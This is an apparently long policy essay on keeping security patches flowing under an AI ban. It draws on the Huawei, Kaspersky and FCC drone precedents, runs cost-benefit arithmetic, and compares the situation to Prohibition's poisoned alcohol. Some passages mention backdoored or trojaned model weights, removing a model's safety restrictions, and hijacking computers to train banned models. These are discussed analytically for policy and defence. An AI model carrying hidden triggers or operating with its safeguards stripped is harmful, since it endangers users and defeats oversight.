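VeraCrypt and yt-dlp both had maintainers who could work in public and downloads that anyone could get in minutes. Each of the three bad cases lacked one or the other. Apple and Telegram worked openly, but their users came to harm because the official copy was hard to reach. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since people remember the disasters and the successes and forget the forks that were quietly abandoned. Still, these two conditions explain the outcomes better than verification does.

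A ban in one country would probably leave maintainers free to work but make their copies of the software harder to reach, as in Iran. If a worldwide ban made maintenance itself a crime, the result would probably be closer to what happened with Tornado Cash. If a law banned certain model weights but not frameworks, PyTorch could continue as before and wouldn't need a fork.

Model weights are harder to take over in this way. When VeraCrypt's developers changed the driver, other programmers could read the new code and see what it did. A volunteer who corrects a banned model usually has to fine-tune it, which may change billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the changes do by reading them. Even an honest volunteer would therefore have trouble proving their good faith.

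## Could a ban keep security patches available?

A government can ban a product and still allow patches for copies already in use. Whether users keep getting security patches depends partly on how officials write the ban. The United States has restricted several widely used foreign technologies since 2019 and treated updates differently each time. It licensed updates for Huawei's phones and networks, ended them for Kaspersky's antivirus software, and blocked them for foreign drones before reversing that decision a month later.

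### Huawei's temporary licence

On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to send them goods, software or technology. This threatened people who already owned Huawei equipment, because Huawei could no longer freely get the American software it needed to support them.

Four days later, the department issued a general licence, which companies could use without applying individually. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) let suppliers support networks that were already fully operational, "including software updates and patches", if a contract for the work existed by 16 May. They could also support handsets available to the public by that date. Researchers could tell Huawei about security flaws in existing equipment, and companies could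 work with it on 5G standards. Most other business with Huawei still needed an individual licence.

The licence was due to expire on 19 August. That day the department extended it to 18 November and added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, according to Winston & Strawn's *BIS Extends Huawei Temporary General License and Clarifies Certain Limitations* (2019). Existing customers could therefore lawfully receive updates for at least six months while the government tightened its restrictions on Huawei.

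### Why Kaspersky's updates had to stop

The Commerce Secretary signed a ban on the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software on 14 June 2024. The ban, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), stopped new sales to Americans from 20 July and all updates from 29 September, 107 days after the signing.

A patch exemption would have defeated the Kaspersky ban, because the department was mainly worried about the updates. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, and Russian law requires companies to help the security services. The department feared that Russia could use an update to install malicious code, or order Kaspersky to withhold updates from chosen customers. Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and add technical safeguards, but the department rejected these offers, partly because employees in Russia would still have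 had access to the systems.

Ordinary users could legally keep the software, but the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that they would bear the security risks themselves.

Most of them didn't get to decide. Kaspersky made a deal with another antivirus product, UltraAV, and in September its software began deleting itself and installing UltraAV on nearly 1 million American machines (SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*). Customers complained that they couldn't accept or decline the change, although Kaspersky had supposedly emailed them weeks earlier (TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban*). The switch avoided a gap in their protection, but it also showed how much control Kaspersky had over their computers.

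### The drone patches that nobody meant to ban

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves radio equipment for sale in the United States and keeps a Covered List of products that it considers a national security risk. In October 2025, it barred makers from modifying listed products that it had already approved, and a software update counts as a modification. The order was supposed to limit imports and marketing "without limiting continued operation or use". When the FCC added foreign-made drones to the list on 22 December, it also blocked security fixes for drones that people could still legally fly.

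The Chinese company DJI made many of those drones. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee noted that police departments, farmers and the operators of power grids and pipelines used them. On 21 January 2026, the FCC's engineering office issued a waiver covering every current DJI consumer and enterprise drone (DroneXL, 2026). The waiver allowed "software and firmware updates that mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including patches and changes that keep a device working with new operating systems (FCC, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions*, 2026).

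The office then issued similar waivers for other products on the day the FCC listed them. The FCC's March notice covers home routers, and its July notice covers robots and power inverters.

| Foreign-made product | Added to the list | Waiver for updates | Original end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 22 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Home routers | 23 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
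| Advanced robots and power inverters | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 1 January 2029 |

In May 2026, the office extended the drone and router waivers to at least 1 January 2029. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) also let makers release security fixes that make a product perform slightly worse. The earlier wording had allowed only updates that didn't worsen the performance figures a maker had reported when it applied for approval.

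The waivers allow makers to publish updates but don't require them to. They removed a legal obstacle that Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* described as a threat to the security of devices already in use. A drafting mistake had put drone owners at risk, and a small office could correct it without weakening the restriction on new drones. The Commerce Department couldn't have done the same for Kaspersky's customers, because it didn't trust the people writing the updates.

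### Writing the exemption for machine learning

A framework such as PyTorch is more like the drones than like Kaspersky, because a ban on dangerous AI would be a response to what people build with the framework, not to doubts about its maintainers' honesty. Their patches would be as trustworthy after the ban as before.

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It doesn't mention patches in its article on restricted research. Its governing council can approve exceptions for activities such as medical technology, but those exceptions concern training runs. The simplest solution would be for the treaty's Research Controls division, which interprets the research article, to declare that the article doesn't cover security repairs. It should do so before the treaty takes effect, because a gap like the month the drones went without lawful patches would be much more dangerous when attackers can turn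 a published fix into a working attack in about an hour.

A ban could use the FCC's definition of permitted updates. In July 2026 the FCC proposed a permanent exemption for updates that maintain existing functions, patch vulnerabilities, or keep a product compatible with supported operating systems and protocols. For machine learning frameworks, the compatibility exemption needs a limit. Making a router work with a new version of Windows doesn't make it more dangerous, but making a framework work with a faster AI chip lets people train larger models in the same time. The exemption could cover compatibility with new operating systems and new versions of Python, and leave support for new AI chips to the rules on training.

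An exemption could also borrow the cut-off date from the Huawei licence and cover only software published before the ban. A cut-off date works less well for software than for phones, because anyone can copy an old program for free. The date would limit which versions get patches, but not how many people use them.

The exemption also has to protect everyone who handles a patch. If maintainers are allowed to write one but the Python Package Index isn't allowed to host it, users still won't get it. The people who report flaws, publish advisories and run the test machines need the same protection.

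### Five ways to keep users safe

A patch exemption would make patching legal, but someone would still have to do it. TorchServe lost its maintainers without any ban, and its users have received no patches since. Five measures would each need their own workers and money.

| Measure | Who would do the work | Who would pay | What would become lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-only branch | The framework's present maintainers | Companies that run existing models | Writing, testing and hosting repairs to old versions |
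| Licensed maintainer | A university or security company | The government, by contract | Taking over an abandoned project and signing its releases |
| Final release without pickle | The present maintainers, before support ends | The project's present sponsors | Publishing one last version and keeping it online |
| Archive of hashes | Universities and libraries | Their ordinary budgets | Listing genuine files and warning about altered ones |
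| Protection for reporters | A national cybersecurity agency | Taxpayers | Keeping and studying a banned copy in order to report a flaw |

**A security-only branch** is a separate line of the code that accepts only security fixes. PyTorch's maintainers could start one from the last version before the ban. If it needed six engineers at $300,000 a year each, staff would cost $1.8 million a year, plus the cost of test machines. Companies that sell access to existing models need the patches for their own servers, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. A government could prevent this by charging a small fee to every large data centre it already inspects under the ban.

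**A licensed maintainer** would be needed if the original team left or the government didn't trust that team. The government would choose an organisation and give it the legal right to receive vulnerability reports, change the code and publish signed releases. Outside volunteers should be able to contribute under a general licence like the one for Huawei, since few would apply for a permit to correct one line of code.

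The licensed maintainer would be an obvious target for attackers, so a second organisation should have to examine and approve each release. The LiteLLM attack of October 2026 would have been harder if the account that approved the release had belonged to a different organisation.

A final PyTorch release could refuse pickle files and load only safetensors, the format that holds no instructions. Kaspersky's last weeks show how much a supplier can do before a deadline, but PyTorch doesn't update itself, so its maintainers couldn't move a million machines overnight and would have to persuade people to install the release.

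A blunt refusal would also break many harmless old models, and their owners would probably stay on the previous version. The maintainers could reduce this problem by announcing the change early and supplying a separate conversion tool to run on an isolated computer. The final release would still contain undiscovered flaws. It would protect users from most known malicious models, but anyone running a public server would still need the security-only branch.

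**An archive of hashes** is the cheapest measure and probably the easiest to defend politically. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that even the Kaspersky ban didn't apply to purely informational services, such as the company's threat reports and training courses, and a list of hashes is also just information. The archive should publish ordinary hashes but leave out the addresses that file-sharing networks calculate from a file's contents, because those would lead people directly to banned models. It could also preserve developers' public keys and list copies known to contain malware.

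**Protection for people who report flaws** would fill a gap in the draft treaty. Its whistleblower rules cover people who reveal violations or serious risks of human extinction. They don't cover someone who reports a password-stealing program in a banned model file, and that person may have broken the law by downloading the file. The Huawei licence partly addressed this problem by letting researchers report flaws to a restricted company. An AI ban could also guarantee that prosecutors won't use a good-faith report as evidence of illegal possession. The guarantee shouldn't cover people who sell the flaw or distribute the model.

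### When a repair also makes training faster

Maintainers sometimes fix faulty code by replacing it with better code that also runs faster. A strict ban on efficiency gains might make that patch illegal, but a loose exemption for security fixes could let somebody label a series of improvements as fixes.

A regulator could allow small gains but measure them against the frozen release. Let *v*<sub>0</sub> be the speed of the frozen release on a fixed set of training tests, and *v*<sub>*n*</sub> the speed after *n* patches. The rule could be

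*v*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ 1.02 *v*<sub>0</sub>

The total gain from all patches could then never exceed 2 percent on those tests. If the regulator compared each release only with the previous one, 12 releases could add about 27 percent in total (1.02^12 ≈ 1.27).

The FCC proposed a similar safeguard for hardware repairs. A maker could replace a component only if the new one didn't "enhance the device's capability or alter its intended use", among other conditions. The principle suits frameworks too, although software engineers would need more precise tests.

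If a regulator insisted on approving every patch in advance, users would have to wait for repairs to flaws that attackers might already know about. Most urgent repairs have nothing to do with training methods. The important fix that PyTorch 2.6.0 lacks, for example, concerns how the program loads files. The law could let maintainers publish repairs to loaders and network code immediately, have officials check them afterwards, and require advance review only for changes to the training code. A dishonest maintainer might hide a training improvement in a supposed loader fix, but the code would be public and the maintainer would risk losing the licence.

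### Would patches keep people using banned software?

Patches would probably slow the rate at which people stop using the software, because safe software is more attractive than unsafe software. If half the users left each year without patches, 25 percent would remain after two years. If only a third left each year with patches, 44 percent would remain. If the ban was meant to end use, its supporters could fairly object that the exemption for patches had kept an extra 19 of every 100 users.

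Patches help keep software in use, which is an objection to them mainly when a government wants the software to disappear. MIRI's agreement allows continued use of existing models anyway. The FCC also meant to let people keep their drones, so patches fit its policy.

A grace period for patches is the obvious compromise, but governments find grace periods hard to end. The Commerce Department extended Huawei's licence on the day it was due to expire. The FCC moved the end of its drone exemption from 2027 to 2029, then proposed making the exemption permanent. It has also begun to allow more than software updates. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the first waiver for hardware changes to a robot already on the market, and Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers* reports a one-year waiver for members of two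 trade groups that represent smaller carriers.

These extensions may have been sensible, since people were still using the equipment. But anyone who supports a ban because patches are supposed to stop after two years can expect pressure to allow a third year. Kaspersky's deadline did hold, probably because customers could easily switch to another antivirus program. The House committees say that replacing an AI model inside a company's products can take months of work, so 107 days might be too short.

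### Who would dare to use a licensed channel?

A licensed channel could create a list of the people who use banned software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* for Huawei required paperwork for every export, and from August 2019 the exporter also had to get a signed statement from the Huawei company involved before sending anything. That was reasonable for large companies with lawyers, but a student who runs an old model at home would be much less willing to sign a form.

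Frameworks do not need such a form. The law can put all the duties on the maintainer and let anyone download a patch without an account. Independent sites could host copies of the same signed file, so that no single organisation saw every visitor. The maintainer could not then contact users individually about an urgent flaw, but most open-source projects already work without that ability.

People who run forbidden weights might still stay away, especially if possession were a crime and they suspected a police trap. The framework branch would help them anyway, because their models need the same PyTorch as a hospital's lawful image classifier, and they could download its patches without revealing what they run. An exemption for general-purpose frameworks would therefore protect many users of forbidden models.

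### How far could support for forbidden weights go?

An exemption for a framework's security patches is easy to justify because the framework has so many lawful uses. It is harder to justify one for forbidden weights, and whether to grant it depends on why the government has forbidden them.

If the government distrusts the developer, its position is close to the one it took on Kaspersky. A new version of the weights from the same developer could contain a new backdoor, so the government has good reason to block it. The FCC has considered a similar distinction, asking whether to allow updates for products listed because of where they were made but not for those listed because of who made them. It has also adopted a rule generally requiring new certification for changes to equipment from companies named on the list. A trusted third party could safely take over a distrusted developer's ordinary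 software, but not its weights, because nobody can check weights by reading them.

If the government bans a model because it thinks the model is too capable, no wording of the law can fully reconcile providing patches with stopping the model's distribution. Replacing the developer with a licensed maintainer doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose a banned model can help design biological weapons, and researchers find a backdoor in it. A licensed maintainer could retrain the model to remove the backdoor, but would then be distributing a more reliable version of what the law forbids.

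A treaty that limits training but leaves old weights lawful would avoid the conflict. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter for each token, so a developer could retrain a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens before reaching 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. That much training would be ample for most repairs.

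A government could keep a model's weights banned and still let people publish security fixes and warnings that don't include the model, such as clean chat templates, hashes of altered copies and the triggers of known backdoors. But users would have no official way to get corrected weights.

This help would reach more people if the law punished distributors but not users, as the Kaspersky ban did. The AI ban's supporters might reasonably refuse to exempt users of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. They would then be accepting worse security for the model's remaining users in order to deter its use.

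## Does the security harm defeat the safety case for a ban?

The unpatched servers and altered copies that a ban could leave behind support two claims. The weak claim is that insecurity is a harm lawmakers should weigh along with the ban's other harms. This is almost certainly true, because even a generous exemption for patches would miss some people. The strong claim is that insecurity undermines the ban's aim, leaving the catastrophe it was meant to prevent about as likely as before.

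A ban is worth its security costs if

*rL* > *S* + *bL*

Here *r* is the amount by which the ban would lower the probability of a catastrophe if nobody got hacked, and *b* is the probability of catastrophe that the insecurity adds back. *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *S* is the ordinary losses from hacking that the ban causes. The weak claim is that *S* is greater than zero. The strong claim is that *b* is at least as large as *r*, in which case the ban fails no matter how small *S* is.

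The comparison leaves out a ban's other downsides, so a ban could pass this test and still be a bad idea. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse.

### A break-even example

This estimate considers a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, and counts only American losses from hacking. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. At $10 million per life, *L* is $3.4 quadrillion, or 3.4 × 10^15 dollars.

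Estimates of what hacking costs now vary widely. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion of losses to online crime in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85 percent of that, and persuading somebody to send money doesn't require a flaw in machine learning software such as PyTorch. But victims often underreport their losses. The FBI's total for ransomware was only $32.3 million from more than 3,600 complaints because many victims left out lost business and repairs, according to Security Point Break (2026). The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

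The table assumes that the ban lasts ten years.

| Extra losses caused by the ban | Cost over ten years | Smallest reduction in risk that pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the FBI's total | $21 billion | 1 in 163,000 |
| 100 percent of the FBI's total | $209 billion | 1 in 16,300 |
| 100 percent of the Consumer Federation's total | $1.48 trillion | 1 in 2,300 |

Even the $21 billion case is pessimistic, because it implies that users of banned AI software would add about $2.1 billion in losses a year, roughly two-thirds of all the non-fraud losses the FBI recorded. The $1.48 trillion case assumes that the ban doubles the highest estimate of all online crime. Even then, lowering the risk by less than 0.05 percentage points would be enough to offset the losses.

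None of this requires concern for people who haven't been born yet. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Jones found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most of the scenarios he modelled, even when he placed no value on future generations. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, twice the Consumer Federation's total.

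The verdict depends much more on *r* than on the losses from hacking. Scher and colleagues treat even a 10 percent chance of extinction as reason enough to act. If a ban cut that chance to 5 percent, the benefit would be $170 trillion, more than 100 times the largest cost in the table. If it cut the chance to 9.99 percent, the benefit would be $340 billion, enough to cover a doubling of the FBI's total but not a doubling of the Consumer Federation's. A reduction of one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion, less than the cost in all three cases.

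A ban in one country might achieve as little as that. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That delay has some value, but the lead might then pass to a less careful developer, which would make *r* negative.

Nobody can measure a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the probability of something that has never happened. With *L* this large, a guessed change that small can seem to justify almost any law. So supporters of a ban should have to explain how it would stop somebody from building the dangerous system, rather than rely on multiplying that guess by *L*.

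Security harm can much more easily defeat the case for a ban with a smaller aim. Suppose a government bans certain model weights to protect companies from hackers. The ban's benefit and harm are then both measured in losses from hacking, so a ban that prevents $2 billion of losses a year but causes $3 billion defeats its purpose.

### How insecurity could add catastrophic risk

If a ban cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, hacked machines and altered models would have to add five percentage points to cancel the benefit. That is a very high bar, and the security harm defeats the safety case only if some plausible chain of events could reach it.

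Attackers could train a forbidden model outside the monitored data centres by hijacking computers, but they would need many of them. The 16 or so H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored need about two years to reach the agreement's training limit. If a good home computer did a twentieth as much useful work as an H100, an attacker would need 320 of them to reach the limit in the same time, and 32,000 for a training run a hundred times larger.

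These figures overstate what an attacker could do. Computers that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. Owners also switch their machines off, or notice that they have become hot and slow. Mining cryptocurrency suits hijacked machines better because each can work alone. The attacker would need expertise in frontier AI research, which Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have. The attacker would also have no particular reason to target users of banned software, since criminals already control plenty of other computers.

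Better algorithms would make hijacked machines more useful. Scher and colleagues warn that if the computation needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. After five years, the run that took 32,000 home computers would take about 130. But by then a determined group could buy 130 computers, so the ban would have failed even if nobody hijacked any. So the supporters' reply that frontier training needs large clusters, not hobbyists' machines, is a good one as long as the restrictions on research hold.

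A trojaned model can do serious harm even if it has only a few victims. One altered coding assistant at a power company could do more damage than thousands on private laptops, and one in the office of the ban's inspectors could weaken the software that monitors AI chips. However, a hidden trigger can't give an old model new abilities. If the ban has stopped the training of more capable models, a trojaned copy could help cause a terrible accident or crime, but it is hard to see how it would produce the superintelligence that the ban exists to prevent. Inspectors and power companies also have the resources to check hashes and refuse copies of unknown origin, so the most dangerous cases are among the easiest to prevent.

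Defenders could lose useful AI tools even if nobody installed a bad copy, as Delangue warned after the July break-in. Rosenquist cites the same incident in *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* and argues that a sweeping ban would probably do far more harm than good. AI also helps maintainers repair software. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

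The ban itself, rather than security decay, would cause this loss, and the size of the loss depends on the kind of ban. A halt on training leaves defenders with every existing model, but a ban on weights could take away the models they use while criminals keep their copies. Even with good tools, defenders may be at a disadvantage for a while. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

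Authorities could also lose track of who uses what if many people moved from public hubs to private file sharing. That loss would be smaller than it might seem, because much American use of Chinese open-weight models is already hard to track, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee.

Losing informants would be more serious. Scher and colleagues rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover secret research. A user who could go to prison for owning an old model is unlikely to tell the police about a stranger who asks odd questions about training a new one, and the police might miss a dangerous project because one witness stayed silent. MIRI's plan largely avoids this problem by leaving ordinary users alone.

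Nobody has estimated *b*, but these possibilities seem far too weak to add several percentage points to the risk of extinction, though they might well add a hundredth of a point. So the strong claim is most plausible against a ban that would have achieved very little.

### Would danger drive people away?

Supporters of a ban can also argue that insecurity helps it, because danger and inconvenience will make people give up the banned software. Economists have studied a similar question, which is whether software companies should refuse patches to people with pirated copies. Rahman, Kannan and Tawarmalani (2006), in *The Countervailing Incentive of Restricted Patch Distribution*, describe the value of a pirated copy in a way that amounts to

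*V* = *v*(1 − *α*)(1 − *β*(1 − *xz*))

The software is worth *v* to the user if nothing goes wrong. The government's effort against piracy, *α*, runs from 0 to 1, and *β* is the chance that a hacker finds a way in. The quality of the patch is *x*, where 1 means it stops every attack. *z* is 1 if people with pirated copies can get the patch and 0 if they can't.

Suppose *v* is 100, *α* is 0.1, *β* is 0.2 and *x* is 0.9. The pirated copy is worth about 88 with the patch and 72 without it. A user whose best lawful alternative is worth 80 would keep using the patched copy but stop using the unpatched one. A user with no good alternative would keep using the software either way, and would be less safe without the patch.

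Researchers disagree about whether withholding patches is good for society. Rahman and colleagues concluded that it can be when the government does little about piracy. August and Tunca (2008), in *Let the Pirates Patch?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that free patching can be best when enforcement is weak and withholding patches can be best when it is strong. One likely reason for the difference is that hackers in the model by Rahman and colleagues choose how much effort to put in, and unpatched machines give them a reason to put in more. *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution* also lets hackers respond in this way, and it found that withholding patches can even increase the number of pirates, because the company raises its price when there are fewer safe substitutes and some customers stop paying.

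These models all include a legal copy that people can buy, and much of the benefit of withholding patches comes from pushing people towards it. A ban on the software removes that option, and it also removes the price effect, since nobody is selling. Deterrence then depends on how the banned software compares with the best lawful alternative. Insecurity should deter people fairly well if an approved AI model does nearly the same job, but much less if the government has banned every model of that quality.

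American experience with alcohol suggests that danger alone is a weak deterrent. The United States banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, and bootleg liquor was often poisonous. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimated drinking from deaths, mental health records and crime statistics. Consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years, although the liquor was still unsafe. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect and might even have increased drinking, perhaps because forbidden things are attractive.

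A danger that people can't perceive should deter them even less. Drinkers heard about poisonings in their own city, but hidden triggers and unpatched flaws usually give no warning. Inconvenience probably deters people more, because they notice straight away when software won't run on a new graphics chip.

### Attacks with open models in autumn 2026

Open release already helps criminals, yet the case against a ban also tends to treat the present situation as safe. The NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three weeks earlier, British officials had seen a surge in the discovery of flaws but no corresponding rise in attacks. Martin explains that the agency attributes the falling cost of such attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to hosted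 ones.

The House committees describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), for a few thousand dollars in computing. Stokel-Walker describes tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

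If a ban prevented the release of more models like this, it would reduce some losses from hacking, but security decay would increase others. *S* could then be negative, meaning that the ban improved security overall. Nobody has the data to say which effect would be larger.

Critics have a strong argument about models that are already public, since developers can't recall weights after releasing them (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A ban in December 2026 would leave GLM-5.3 with every criminal who had downloaded it, while law-abiding companies deleted their copies. Any gain would have to come from denying attackers the better models of 2027 and later, which requires developers to stop publishing them. An American ban on *using* Chinese models wouldn't make a company in Beijing stop, so the United States would suffer the harm from insecure copies and get little of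 the benefit. A worldwide ban on *release* could bring the benefit, which would grow as defenders patched their systems while attackers were stuck with old models. Resellers of hosted models would remain a problem under either ban.

The NCSC's report also gives some support to both sides. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers were exploiting and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. Open models are therefore less of a threat to people who keep their systems in order. But good practice normally includes installing patches, which users of a frozen framework can't do, so they would face faster and cheaper attacks without the main defence.

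*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* points out that people who don't patch also harm other users of the network. An attacker can use an infected machine to send malware to its owner's contacts or steal the records of a company's customers. Rahman and colleagues add that after finding one way in, a hacker can attack every other machine with the same flaw with practically no extra work, so a large group of unpatched machines attracts more effort. If each infected machine did nine times as much damage to other people as to its owner, extra losses of $21 billion for the owners would mean about $209 billion in total. That total matters a good deal in judging a narrow ban, but it would still be small compared with the benefit of a ban that substantially lowered the risk of extinction.

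### Poisoned alcohol and people who break the law

Some supporters of a ban might say that harm to people who use banned software shouldn't count, because those people chose to break the law. Americans had this argument during Prohibition. Factories could still make industrial alcohol, but the government required them to add poisons so that nobody would drink it. Bootleggers stole it and hired chemists to remove the poisons, who only partly succeeded. In 1927 the Treasury Department made factories add more wood alcohol, which can blind or kill. Officials reasoned that people would stop drinking once they heard about the new formula, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019).

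The usual estimate is that poisoned alcohol had killed 10,000 people by 1933, but nobody seems to know where the number came from. The Saturday Evening Post found it in a book by Edward Behr. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017) traces it to the journalist Deborah Blum, who attributed it only to "some estimates." Blum's extract on History News Network gives 400 deaths in New York City in 1926 and 700 the next year. The Saturday Evening Post gives the same two numbers but doesn't limit them to New York. Either way, the 400 people died before the stronger formula arrived, so the rise of 300 is a better guide to its effect, though heavier drinking may have caused some of that rise.

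The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a much higher figure. It quotes the writer Thomas Coffey, who put deaths from poisoned liquor across the country at 4,154 in 1925, compared with 1,064 in 1920. These numbers probably include many people who weren't poisoned. Statistics in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy show 1.0 deaths from alcoholism per 100,000 people in 1920 and 3.6 in 1925. With populations of about 106 million and 116 million, that implies about 1,060 and 4,180 deaths. Coffey's figures are so close to these that they seem to be a count of all deaths from alcoholism. The government's poison may well have killed thousands of people, but the evidence for any particular number is poor.

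Ravenna (2025) describes the moral dispute in *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway*. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, which had campaigned for Prohibition, called anyone who drank industrial alcohol "a deliberate suicide." Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, replied that the government knew the poison wasn't stopping people from drinking and was therefore morally responsible for the deaths, even if not legally.

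Wheeler's view has some force if a person understands the danger, has a good lawful alternative and puts nobody else at risk. Many drinkers failed at least one of these conditions. Rich people could get medicinal whiskey or drink on cruises abroad, but poor people had to drink what was available. Although drinkers knew that some liquor was poisoned, they couldn't tell which. The Prohibition unit's chief chemist admitted in 1923 that only a skilled chemist with a well-equipped laboratory could detect wood alcohol. The usual penalty for breaking the law was a fine, so death was far out of proportion to the offence.

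A person who downloads a banned model is in a similar position, because even experts can't reliably find a hidden trigger. Harm to that person should count nearly in full. Harm to a company's customers, who may not know that the company uses the model, should count in full.

The government would be less directly responsible than it was in the 1920s, because officials would be letting patches lapse rather than poisoning anything. But forbidding willing maintainers to publish patches would still make it partly responsible, especially if a short exemption in the law could have prevented the harm with few drawbacks.

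The size of the discount applied to this harm rarely changes the verdict on a ban that would substantially reduce the risk of extinction. If the $21 billion of extra losses counted for half as much, the ban would offset them by lowering that risk by one in 326,000 instead of one in 163,000. The discount could change the verdict on a ban whose benefits and security losses were nearly equal.

The poisonings also turned many Americans against Prohibition and the Anti-Saloon League, and supporters of an AI ban should worry about a similar backlash. If criminals shut down a few hospitals through a flaw that nobody could lawfully patch, voters might demand repeal, which would bring back the risk that the ban had removed. This would need only a handful of victims, and it is a more believable way for insecurity to defeat a ban than a network of hijacked home computers.

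### Would the argument condemn every prohibition?

Opponents of other prohibitions have long argued that the illegal version of a product is more dangerous than the legal one. The Cato Institute cites Richard Cowan's "Iron Law of Prohibition", the claim that stricter enforcement makes a banned substance more potent. Whiskey has more alcohol per bottle than beer, so the same amount of alcohol is easier to hide. During Prohibition, beer prices rose by more than 700 percent but spirits prices by only 270 percent, and people drank more spirits. Black-market goods are also more likely to contain dangerous additives. Cato applies the lessons of Prohibition to drugs, tobacco, gambling and insider trading.

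The point about potency doesn't carry over well to model weights. More capable models usually have larger files and need more powerful computers, so people hiding models might prefer weaker ones. The point about additives carries over almost perfectly, with malicious code and planted triggers in place of wood alcohol.

This objection, though, would also apply to widely accepted bans. Smugglers of radioactive material may well poison themselves, and they certainly handle it less safely than a licensed laboratory would. Hardly anybody thinks governments should therefore let people trade it freely, because the law exists to protect everyone else. A ban on training superhuman AI has the same kind of purpose, and harm to the people who use insecure copies doesn't make superhuman AI any more likely.

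The objection works much better against a ban that is supposed to protect the users themselves. Let *u* be the share of use that continues after the ban, and *k* the number of times more harmful each use becomes. Users as a group are better off only if

*uk* < 1

If people drank about 65 percent as much in the later years of Prohibition as they had before it, the law reduced the total harm to drinkers only if the average drink was less than about 1.5 times as harmful as before. It may have done so. Deaths from alcoholism averaged a little over five per 100,000 people in 1911–14 and a little under four in 1927–29. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, which heavy drinking can cause, by about 10 to 20 percent. Cato objects that deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis had already fallen during the First World War, before enforcement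 began, so the comparison with 1911–14 overstates the law's effect.

The same test is harder to pass for a ban on Chinese weights meant to protect American users from tampered models. Suppose the ban cut downloads from 100,000 to 20,000, so that *u* is 0.2, but left the remaining users with copies uploaded by strangers. Using the rough shares from Hugging Face, assume that one model in 45,000 is malicious before the ban and one in 1,300 after it, so *k* is about 35. Malicious downloads would then rise from about two to about 15. The ban would protect users only if at least 13 of the 80,000 prevented downloads would have done similar harm because of something the developers had put in the official weights.
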